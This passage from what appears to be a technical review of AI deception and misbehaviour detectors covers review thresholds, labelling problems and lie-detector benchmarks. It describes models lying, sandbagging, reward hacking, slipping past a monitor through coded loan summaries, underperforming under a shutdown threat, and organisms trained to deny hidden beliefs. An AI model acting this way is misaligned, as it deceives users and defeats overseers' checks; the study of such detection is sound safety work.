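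The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 1,014 runs came from only 100 tasks and the detector always gave the same verdict on runs of the same task, they would count as only 100 observations. The upper limit for f would then be 3%, and the PPV at a 0.1% base rate could be as low as 3%. Real runs fall somewhere between this case and full independence. For one of their benchmarks, Abbasi and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling whole groups of runs that shared a user task, which accounts for this dependence.

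The rule of three also applies to misses, but it is a poor approximation for very small classes. With five cases and no misses, it puts the upper limit of the miss rate at 60%, while the exact calculation gives 45%.

### Choosing an operating point by cost

Suppose reviewing a run costs C and missing a real case costs L. If the probability that a run contains misbehaviour is q, the expected cost of not reviewing the run is qL, so review is worthwhile when q is greater than C/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses this rule to decide when a person should check an AI system's answer.

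If a review takes ten minutes and a missed reward hack wastes ten hours of work, the break-even probability is 1.7%. This is about the PPV of METR's detector at a 0.1% base rate, so reading all its flags would barely save time. If reviewers overlook a quarter of the real cases they read, the break-even probability rises to 2.2%, and the reviews would take more time than they save. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes a similar allowance for errors that remain after review.

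The PPV alone isn't enough to set the threshold, because it averages over all flagged runs, and runs just above the threshold are less likely to contain the behaviour than those with high scores. The invented detector from the beginning caught 80% of reward hacks at a threshold of 50 and 95% at a threshold of 20. In 10,000 runs with a 1% base rate, the lower threshold adds 15 true positives and 1,485 false alarms. The overall PPV at the lower threshold is still 4.6%, but only 1% of the extra flags are real hacks. Lowering the threshold therefore makes sense only if catching one more hack is worth more than 100 reviews.

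The table gives the total of reviews and misses for the same 10,000 runs, with each miss converted to an equivalent number of reviews. The totals apply if reviewers read every flag and make no mistakes.

| Threshold | Flags to review | Misses | Cost if a miss equals 10 reviews | Cost if a miss equals 50 reviews | Cost if a miss equals 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,075 | 5 | 2,125 | 2,325 | **3,075** |
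| 50 | 575 | 20 | 775 | **1,575** | 4,575 |
| 80 | 154 | 45 | **604** | 2,404 | 9,154 |

The best threshold also depends on the base rate. If a miss is as bad as 50 reviews but only 0.1% of runs contain reward hacking, the total loss is equivalent to about 330 reviews at a threshold of 80 and 608 at a threshold of 50. With no detector it would be 500, so the team would be better off without the detector than using it at a threshold of 50.

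In practice, the number of available reviewers often determines the false positive rate a developer can accept. METR settled on 5% because its staff can review about 5% of runs. That works when the behaviour is rare, but reviewers also have to read the true positives, which add many more flags when the behaviour is common. With METR's error rates, the detector would flag 5.8% of runs at a 1% base rate and 13.2% at a 10% base rate.

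A 5% limit makes sense for an organisation reviewing a few thousand evaluation runs. At the same rate, a company checking a million coding sessions a day would get about 50,000 false alarms a day. It would need a much stricter threshold, a cheaper first review, or a second detector to check the first one's flags. If two detectors with METR's error rates made independent errors, requiring both to flag a run would raise the PPV at a 1% base rate from 15% to 75% but lower the sensitivity from 87% to 76%. Two language models reading the same transcript probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain in PPV would be smaller.

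The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after a flag. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that looks for calls in which an agent leaks information. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign calls, 24% of its flags were real leaks. That may be acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer. If a flag stops the agent, what matters is the share of episodes with at least one flag, which was 59%. The share would have been 69% if flags were independent, but false alarms tended to occur in the same episodes. A system that halts agents therefore needs a threshold based on whole episodes.

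Some teams can't quantify the harm from a miss but can decide what miss rate they will tolerate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes how to set the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a chosen limit. The false alarm rate was high when the limit was low, so a team using this method still needs to check whether it has enough reviewers to handle the false alarms.

The right threshold usually differs between classes. An agent that deletes a customer's data does more harm than one that exaggerates its test results, so a lower threshold and a much lower PPV may be acceptable for destructive actions.

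## Why deception is hard to label

Sensitivity and PPV both depend on the labels in the truth set. Deception is much harder to prove than scorer tampering, where a reviewer can usually point to a line of code as proof. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to work on deception detectors is the lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

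The three Google DeepMind researchers focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give somebody a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and known falsehoods that aren't meant to mislead. They also leave out sycophancy, because developers can measure it from behaviour and probably reduce it with ordinary training, whereas a strategic deceiver that knew about the tests might try to defeat them.

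To apply this definition, an annotator has to know what the model believed, what its goal was, and whether it chose its words for their effect on the listener. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 benchmarks, avoids some of this with a broader definition. It counts any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, including an invented citation. But it also separates deception that is a side effect of training from deception that serves a goal, and an annotator again has to know why the model produced the output to tell these apart. Suppose a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The annotator would see the same sentence whether the model lacked the facts, had learned to agree with users, or was trying to keep the user engaged.

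### Planned deception and trained reflexes

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect can't help fooling predators, because its body looks like a stick. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but it does so by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may simply have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Of these examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic deception, because the player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks.

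Distinguishing deliberate deception from a learned habit takes an experiment. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the whining is more likely to be a learned habit than an attempt to deceive. Testers can run a similar experiment on a language model by changing what the prompt implies about the listener's knowledge and checking whether the model's statements change accordingly.

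Earlier researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which read each summary and made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Nobody has settled whether it planned to hide the information or whether training left it with a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect the second explanation to be right, because the training was so narrow, but they think it needs further investigation.

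A bank would want a detector to flag these summaries whatever the model intended, and it could label them as biased without knowing the intent. The label is uncertain only if the behaviour class is strategic deception. Habits and plans may also have little in common inside the model, so a probe could detect one and miss the other. If the truth set mixes them, a single sensitivity figure hides that difference, as any pooled score would.

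### Role-play

Language models trained to be honest assistants have rarely deceived anyone without encouragement, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that invite deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses such situations to measure honesty separately from accuracy. In one, the model is an agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident that only the model knows about, the President asks whether the documents are secure.

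Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were. MASK's labelling procedure would count this reply as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the reply also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novel would. Gemini may have been writing dialogue for a lying character, which an author can do without trying to deceive the reader.

Smith and colleagues tested whether models find these situations credible by asking several Google models whether each prompt was likely to occur in real use. All the models except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real developers. When asked to guess each prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose AI safety researcher for MASK but rarely for the control set.

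This is suggestive but not conclusive. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a model may judge a prompt implausible when asked about it without having considered the matter while answering. Gemma's different result also means that a label may be right for one model's answer but wrong for another's.

The same doubt affects a popular test in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. The bot receives a tip and can break company policy by trading on it. If it does, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A denial could be a real attempt to deceive the manager, or the model could be playing the part the researchers wrote for it.

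A model that appears to lie may just be following instructions. In an early version of a dataset called Harm Pressure, a user asks a multiple-choice question, adds that the correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong letter isn't necessarily a lie, even if the model answers correctly without the threat. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting their plan. It may have been combining a refusal with the required format, or it may have been trying to deceive the user and doing it badly. The dataset's developers have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

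MALT's prompted sandbagging runs have a similar weakness. The sabotage in them is real, but the apparent motive comes partly from METR's edits to the reasoning traces.

Role-play is a weaker excuse for a model's behaviour when the model can act outside the conversation, because an agent that plays an embezzler while it has access to a real bank account takes real money.

### Prompts that change what a model believes

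For many truth sets, testers infer a model's belief in one context and assume the model still holds it in another. They ask a question neutrally, ask it again with some pressure to lie, and label a changed answer as a lie. This method fails if the second prompt changed the model's belief.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. The usual procedure would label this a lie, because the claim is false and Gemini identifies itself correctly when the prompt doesn't give it another identity. They then told the model "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked it to describe itself. After a MASK prompt, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly. After the Qwen prompt it generally didn't, and only convincing evidence or prompts resembling a jailbreak made it give up the claim. Smith and colleagues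 conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its answer was honest but wrong.

Another explanation is that Gemini kept following its system prompt. To test this, they changed the prompt to "Pretend you are Qwen", and the follow-up question worked again. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a request to stop role-playing clearly cancels an instruction to pretend, but not necessarily a plain statement of identity.

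The effect also needs a plausible claim. Telling Gemini that it was an obviously fictional character didn't produce the effect. The problem is therefore probably worse for facts about the model or its situation, which a prompt can credibly change, than for well-known facts about the world.

### Why the transcript may not be enough

Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its actions. If we know two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often make a good guess at the third. For example, we know that a dog wants the food on the table, so its actions tell us something about whether it thinks anyone is watching. Researchers disagree about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so they have to infer both its beliefs and its goals from its actions. In a chat, the model's only actions are more statements, and if two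 of them conflict, it isn't obvious which one reflects its belief.

Whether a transcript is deceptive also depends on the intent of the agent that produced it. Suppose two agents produce identical transcripts, with the same wrong answer, in a test of dangerous capabilities. One couldn't solve the problem, while the other could have but chose to fail. Only the second agent was sandbagging, so the two transcripts need different labels.

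A detector that reads only the text has to give both transcripts the same score, so it can do no better than guessing on pairs like this, even with a better prompt. Both the detector and the annotator need other evidence, such as the agent's activations or its results on related tasks.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around these problems and think that none of them is enough alone.

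#### Labelling falsehood instead of intent

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, ignore intent and count any statement the model believes to be false as a lie. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model names Toronto as the capital of France, they count that as a lie, even though it misled nobody. They chose this definition because it covers exactly the false statements that someone with access to only the model could in principle detect. Developers can ignore a detector's flags when they expect false statements.

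This removes the hardest part of labelling, but the label still requires evidence of what the model believes. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. They counted the model as lying on a question if it was right at least 75% of the time with the password and its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points without it. They acknowledge that the model might believe its wrong answers or have no settled belief about them. They consider the evidence against this significant but not definitive, and think their test settings generally establish belief well enough.

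Definitions of lying also differ. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model generally knows the truth but was temporarily confused. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model knows at the time that it is lying, which would exclude the confused answer.

Role-play is also ambiguous, because a statement such as "Harry Potter is a teenage wizard" is false about the real world but true about the books.

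Another difficulty is choosing which statement to check. In one MASK conversation, a church's AI assistant admitted that the staff knew about rodents in the building but invented reassuring details, such as a claim that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks each answer against a single proposition, in this case that the staff knew about them, so it labelled the reply honest. An LLM judge that read the whole conversation called it deceptive. Smith and colleagues found many disagreements of this kind and often agreed with the judge. However, if the judge's verdicts became the labels, the judge would score 100% as a detector.

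(MASK's main purpose is to compare how often different models lie, and label errors do less harm there, because they may affect all the models similarly.)

A truth set that counts only lies as deception also leaves out true statements that mislead. Shi and colleagues found that all 50 benchmarks they reviewed test for false content, but only nine test for omissions and only three touch on statements that are technically true but misleading. Omissions are hard to label because a labeller must decide what the model should have mentioned.

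#### Labelling from the reasoning trace

Smith and colleagues accept that the label is generally unambiguous when a model writes in its reasoning trace that it plans to mislead someone. They add that the most sophisticated deception they know of in current models relies on written reasoning. This narrows their main claim considerably, because the most serious shortage is then of examples where the model deceives without writing down its plan. Even a written plan can be ambiguous, though, since in the trading test it could belong to the character the model is playing rather than to the model itself.

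The drawback is that deception without a written plan gets labelled as benign, so a detector that recognises only explicit plans could get a perfect score. Future models may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down, or write it in a code that people can't read, and these labels would then miss more deception.

#### Training models to deceive

Testers can't be sure of the label even when they train a model organism to deceive, because training acts on behaviour and may produce only a reflex. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

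Another option is to train a model on synthetic documents until it holds a known belief, then train it to lie about that belief. The tester still has to check that the model holds the belief, using the same methods as for any other model, because the training sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. If the model learns to hide the belief thoroughly, asking about it no longer reveals whether the model holds it. One possible solution is to choose beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman may use feminine word endings when it translates into French.

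Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. This supports the argument that existing labels are unreliable, although weak evidence of a belief doesn't show that the belief is absent. (The team also trained its own models, whose hidden beliefs appear in their reasoning traces.)

A tester can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it claims only if some method exposes the lie in at least one setting. The truth set therefore leaves out lies that no method can expose, so the measured sensitivity is probably too high, as with METR's keyword search.

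#### Collecting cases from real use

When agents do real work, their actions can contradict their words, which is better evidence of what they believe than a chat provides. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases, including reward hacking. But suspicious behaviour in real work has many possible innocent explanations, and much of it may be reflexive. Current models might not deceive strategically in ordinary use at all, in which case there would be no examples to collect.

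#### Hoping that simple cases generalise

A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that it will fail. They object that nobody can check whether it works without confidently labelled examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want to know before delaying a release because of a detector's warning.

Results so far are discouraging even for the easier step of generalizing from one kind of lie to another. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that fine-tuned detectors barely outperformed prompting alone on lies unlike those in their training data.

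#### Testing without individual labels

Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no label for each statement. Two equally skilled players compete in a game where lying helps, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful. This test doesn't measure sensitivity or PPV. The detector might also succeed by learning the rules of the game. In Werewolf, where some players have a secret role that rewards lying, it could learn to recognise that role.

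### What actions can settle

Many behaviours that users care about can be labelled without a theory of what the model believes. When METR's agent replaced the computer's clock function to make its program seem faster, the evidence was in its code. Tool logs can show that an agent deleted a branch or uploaded an access token. In ControlArena, a program checks whether the agent completed its harmful side task.

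Smith and colleagues largely accept this reply. They think clearly specified behaviour in current models may be much easier to detect, but that detecting it is a different task from detecting strategic deception. Cooney and colleagues draw a similar distinction by how people will use the detector. If it is one of several tools for catching harmful behaviour, the test set may only need evidence that the behaviour occurred. But if a developer wants to claim with confidence that a model has no hidden goal, the tester also has to establish what the model believes.

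Labels based on actions still require some judgement. An agent that edits a test may be cheating or fixing a real error, and the annotator needs to know what the task allowed. Because METR counts failed attempts, annotators must also judge what the agent intended.

How much a label depends on belief or intent varies between classes:

| Behaviour class | Evidence for the label | What may remain uncertain | Dependence on belief or intent |
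|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a scorer, deleting data, leaking credentials | code, tool logs and the rules of the task | whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule | low |
| Sycophancy | answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion | whether the model changed its belief or only its answer | low |
| Other reward hacking | the submitted work and what the user wanted | whether a shortcut was an exploit or just poor work | moderate |
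| Lying | a false statement and evidence of what the model believed | whether the prompt changed the belief or invited role-play | high |
| Sandbagging | better results on similar tasks in other conditions | whether the agent underperformed deliberately | high |
| Strategic deception | tests that vary the listener's knowledge and the model's incentives | the model's goal, and whether it chose its words to serve that goal | very high |

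The ratings depend on how the tester defines the class. Shi and colleagues treat most current sycophancy and gaming of tasks as side effects of training, but warn that a more capable model could do either strategically. A sycophancy label that requires only a changed answer is correct whether the behaviour is a side effect or strategic, but one that requires a desire to please the user is as hard to verify as a deception label.

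Comparing groups of runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, can provide better evidence of sandbagging than any single run, but it doesn't label individual runs.

A tester can often split a difficult class into a part that can be labelled from the agent's actions alone and a part that needs more evidence. For example, an agent might report that all its tests passed when its log shows that three failed. The log proves that the report was false, but the agent may have misread the log rather than lied. The tester can label the run as a false report and add a separate label for lying only if there is further evidence, such as a reasoning trace that mentions the failures. The detector's sensitivity and PPV for false reports are then usable even if annotators never agree on which of those reports were lies.

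## Lie detectors tested on each type of lie

Several teams have built truth sets of lies despite these difficulties. Most ignore intent and count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says under neutral prompts. The teams have found that a detector can separate one type of lie from honest answers almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on another.

### Early probes and Liars' Bench

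In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, to detect lies. They trained it on statements of fact that followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe's score for an answer is the average over its tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceed, when it should have used the score that 1% of the answers exceed. With the correction, sensitivity on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction did not affect how the probe ranked the answers, so its AUROC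 would not have changed.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, covers more ways of lying. It includes lies that models tell because of a prompt and lies that they have learned through training. Its settings include these six:

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it believes otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | gives a wrong answer about a simple fact because the system prompt asks it to deceive | it answers correctly under at least four neutral prompts |
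| Convincing game | claims a trait, such as selfishness, that contradicts its usual description of itself | its self-description under neutral prompts |
| Harm pressure, choice | picks a different option when the user states a harmful aim | its answer to the same question under neutral prompts |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | denies knowing the answer when the user states a harmful aim | its answer to the same question under neutral prompts |
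| Gender secret | denies knowing the user's gender, after training to assume one | its answers to other questions fit that gender |
| Soft trigger | does badly on a reading test when the prompt contains certain phrases, after training | it reacts to related phrases that were absent from its training |

The false statements are about the outside world, the model's own knowledge or character, or the user. The model lies in some cases because it was instructed to, and in others because the request was dangerous or because of its training. A detector could learn to recognise any of these subjects or reasons instead of the lie.

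Kretschmar and colleagues tested activation probes and a classifier based on follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues report that both had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. The invented detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would score 87.5%. Detectors failed most often when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

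### Training on instructed lies and testing on other types

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used Liars' Bench in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to study how much access an outside auditor needs. They trained small neural networks as probes on up to 3,000 transcripts from each of four models in the instructed deception setting. The probes received the question, the reply, a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to the reply's tokens, and activations from up to six layers.

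On new statements from the same setting, the probes with full access had an average AUROC of 0.99. Goyal and colleagues then applied them, without retraining, to three other settings, where the average was 0.67:

| Type of lie | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure, choice | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | no data |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | no data |
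| Harm pressure, knowledge, denials only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | no data |
| Convincing game | 0.81 | no data | no data | 0.79 |

The table has gaps because Kretschmar and colleagues dropped models that lied too rarely in a setting or had no consistent self-description to contradict.

The probe's AUROC of 0.87 on Qwen is lower than a simple word-matching rule would score. In the knowledge setting, a lie is always a denial of knowledge, while most of Qwen's honest replies are a plain yes. A rule that flags any reply starting with "no" or "I don't" would catch 540 of Qwen's 571 lies (95% sensitivity) and flag 47 of its 2,000 honest replies (a 2.4% false positive rate), for an AUROC of 0.96. The same rule would score 0.92 on Llama, far above the probe's 0.56, and would match the probe on Mistral.

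Keeping only the denials removes this shortcut, because the detector then has to distinguish a model hiding its knowledge from one that doesn't know. On this harder test, the probes scored between 0.62 and 0.69. The figure for Qwen is rough because it is based on only 47 honest denials.

The high scores on instructed deception may have a similar cause. The probes never received the system prompt, but the model processed it, and its activations may carry traces of the instruction to deceive. The harm pressure settings contain no such instruction. In the convincing game, where the Llama probe did best, some system prompts do tell the model to lie. Goyal and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, but the settings also differ in other ways. For example, the choice setting requires a single-letter answer, whereas the probes were trained on replies of a sentence or two.

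If the probes were learning features of the training setting, more training data should improve them in that setting without helping elsewhere. The results roughly fit this prediction. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC on instructed deception from 0.94 to 0.99 and lowered the average on the other types from 0.70 to 0.67. But Gemma's probe improved on the convincing game, while Mistral's got much worse on harm pressure choices.

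### Fine-tuned detectors on 12 settings

Such failures may occur because the training lies are too artificial or uniform. Hopkins and colleagues therefore collected lies that open models produced themselves under several kinds of pressure. They built 12 settings and labelled about 200,000 examples from eight model families.

To find possible lies, the researchers compared the model's neutral answer to a question with its answer under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play. In some settings, they also asked a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" to see whether the model would stick to its answer. GPT-5 then judged each case with access to the correct answer and other details of the test.

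In a chess setting, the system prompt included a warning that the model's rating was close to a limit and that exceeding it would lead to permanent shutdown. The model chose a worse move than it had without the threat, and repeated that choice when asked to reconsider. In another setting, a star marked the correct answer in each worked example but a wrong answer in the real question. The model picked the starred answer and justified it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star.

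The judge changed about 25% of the original labels, and 46% in the self-sycophancy setting, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own. Sycophancy labels were unreliable because models sometimes change their answers at random, and the original procedure counted these changes as sycophantic when they happened to agree with an opinion the user had expressed.

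The judge's labels are probably better, but there is little evidence for this. GPT-5 agreed with one of the researchers on 53 of 65 examples, including all 10 for sycophancy, 9 of 10 for sandbagging and 6 of 10 for games. The judge's instructions also counted evasion, exaggeration and half-truths as lying, which is a broader definition than stating something the model believes is false.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples in each training set, and tested on the other half. On the types used for training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above the same models' score with prompting alone. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and training on more types of lie did not help the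 detectors generalise.

A detector trained on one kind of sycophancy recognised other kinds fairly well. Training on cases where a model denied being able to work with ASCII images also helped detectors in the chess setting, perhaps because both involve hiding an ability. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging. AutoMonitor-Bench found a similar problem outside deception. A detector trained on insecure code was still poor at catching specification gaming.

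The team gives three possible explanations for the failure to generalise:

- A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. It may pick the starred option for one reason and then generate a justification from the question, without anything in the second process registering that the star mattered.
- Some of the labelled lies, such as the sycophantic ones, may be reflexes, so the detector learns to recognise agreement.
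- The pressure may change what the model believes, so the detector learns to notice the change of context.

Models were better at judging a transcript when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had, which gives some support to the explanation about self-knowledge. The team also suggests that the difference could arise because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

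#### Why large prompted models did so well

Qwen3-235B, a larger model with no fine-tuning, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, the best result in the study. This doesn't necessarily mean that it can recognise lying in general. In the debate settings, the system prompt explicitly told the debating model to lie, so any detector that could read the prompt could get the answer from it. Several of the detector prompts also included the definitions of lying that GPT-5 had used to assign the labels. Two capable language models that apply the same definitions to the same transcript will often agree, even if the definitions don't identify lies correctly.

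The result is still useful to developers who want to flag conduct that fits those definitions. But it left little room to test whether fine-tuning would help larger models, and the team's attempts with Qwen3-235B were inconclusive.

### Models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues first tried to get the labels right. They trained 13 model organisms with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, building nearly every kind on both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The behaviours were inventing academic citations in answers about AI safety, promoting itself over rival models, praising the work of Anthropic researchers too warmly, steering users away from anything that harms animals, assuming the user was a man, assuming the user was a woman, and deliberately doing badly at mathematics questions in English.

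To make each organism, the team wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it when asked. They collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 edit them for consistency, and trained the model on the edited responses without the prompt. The organism's reasoning trace discusses the secret, but its answer denies it. For example, when asked directly whether the user is male or female, one organism writes in its trace that it knows the user is female, then answers that it has no information.

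#### How the team checked beliefs

The team kept only responses in which the reasoning trace clearly showed the belief. But the organisms had learned from traces that mention the secret, so they might write such thoughts out of habit. The team therefore also gave them unfamiliar tasks where the belief mattered but was not mentioned. Among organisms with a gender secret, those built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the right gender in 60% of cases and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

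A model doesn't need to score 100% here, because it can often answer such a question well without using its belief. Comparing it with older organisms is more informative. The Liars' Bench organism that should have assumed the user was a man did so in 49% of cases. Another, trained to believe the user was a woman, assumed a man 23% of the time. If that organism denies knowing the user's gender, it is hard to say what it is lying about.

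Another weakness of the older organisms is that many are based on Llama 3.3 70B. Before any such training, this model admitted to hidden behaviours it didn't have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. A confession from a Llama-based organism is therefore weak evidence that the model knows about its hidden behaviour.

#### Four detectors on prompted lies

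For comparison, the team built a test set of prompted lies called Varied Deception. It has about 5,000 answers to trivia questions that the model gets right under a neutral prompt. The system prompts for these answers come from a pool of 64 that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. The team tested four detectors:

| Detector | How it works |
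|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reads the reasoning trace and answer, without the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied |
| Apollo probe | a linear probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reads activations from the answer |
| Did-You-Lie probe | the tester asks the model whether it lied, and a probe reads the activations as it answers yes or no |
| Unrelated questions | the tester asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer, and a classifier uses the probabilities of yes and no |

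On prompted lies from 31 open models, all four detectors tended to do better the more capable the model was. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Cooney and colleagues suggest that more capable models may represent their own honesty in a form that is easier to read.

For the reasoning judge, the trend also partly reflects how much reasoning the models write down. Its four lowest scores, between 0.52 and 0.60, were on Llama 3.3 and older Gemma models, which don't produce a separate reasoning trace. The judge had only the wrong answer to judge, which was not enough to distinguish a lie from a mistake. It scored up to 0.99 on the strongest models, whose traces often reveal the lie.

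The trend was also very uneven. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 on GLM-4.7 but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, which ranks higher on the capability index.

#### The same detectors on trained lies

On the trained organisms, the two probes and the classifier did much worse. The table gives medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
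|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

(The paper's separate results for the two untrained Qwen models give somewhat different starting points, such as 0.93 and 0.88 for the Did-You-Lie probe, but the fall is large either way.)

Part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the thresholds, which the team set so that each detector would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, which means its sensitivity was only about four percentage points higher than its false positive rate. A threshold suited to these conversations would have given a better result, but an auditor who doesn't know how a model lies would have trouble finding one.

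To test whether training caused the fall, the team gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions scored 0.50 and 0.51, so they failed on this kind of lie even when it came from a prompt. Both detectors had probably learned something specific to false answers about trivia. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training does seem to make the lie harder for this probe to detect. The comparison covers only one of the hidden behaviours and one base model.

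The reasoning judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this truth set favours the judge, because the team discarded every response whose trace did not show the hidden belief.

None of the detectors can support a confident claim that a model has no hidden goal. Even on prompted lies, the best detector that didn't read the reasoning trace scored 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models in the study. If that score meant a sensitivity of 91% and a false positive rate of 9%, and 1% of statements were lies, the PPV would be 9%.

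### The Aletheia's Quest contest

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* page describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams competed to build lie detectors for three families of models. In one track, detectors could read and question the suspect model, with help from a small trusted model. In the other, they could also access the suspect model's activations. The organisers used the same belief-based definition of lying as Liars' Bench and paid outside groups to create the datasets.

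The organisers' baseline, a prompted language model, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the Iris validation set but only 0.56 on the Notus validation set. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, finished with averages of 0.93 without activations and 0.95 with them. A team called SAIN overtook it on the last day with about 0.95 without activations and 0.97 with them. These scores are probably inflated, because teams could submit a new version every half hour and adjust it to the leaderboard. EleutherAI alone tried around 290 detectors. The organisers reserved a hidden test set for the final ranking.

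EleutherAI's detector mostly checks facts. The trusted model writes its own answer to the user's question, lists the claims in the suspect's reply, and judges whether any of them is false or misleading. This works well when the suspect lies about facts that both models have learned. The detector would also flag an honest mistake, and it might miss a lie about a fact the trusted model hasn't learned.

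After the contest, EleutherAI tested how well a detector can spot lies using knowledge it shares with the model being judged. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply counted as a lie only for the questions Gemma could answer. Since the reply never varied, its wording could not help a detector, yet three language models separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

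They could do this because different models tend to know the same facts. Checking whether the trusted model could answer the question gave an AUROC of 0.82 alone, and once the team accounted for this, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from chance. A detector like this may work well in practice, but its score is not evidence that it can recognise lying. It would be little help with lies about a model's own goals, because no other model can look those up.

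EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset but reversed on at least one other, giving honest answers higher scores than lies. If a developer trusts it, a reversed probe is worse than a useless one, because a strict threshold would flag mainly honest answers.

### How much label errors could explain

Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a share a of the examples labelled as lies really are lies, and a share b of those labelled honest are lies as well. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

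measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

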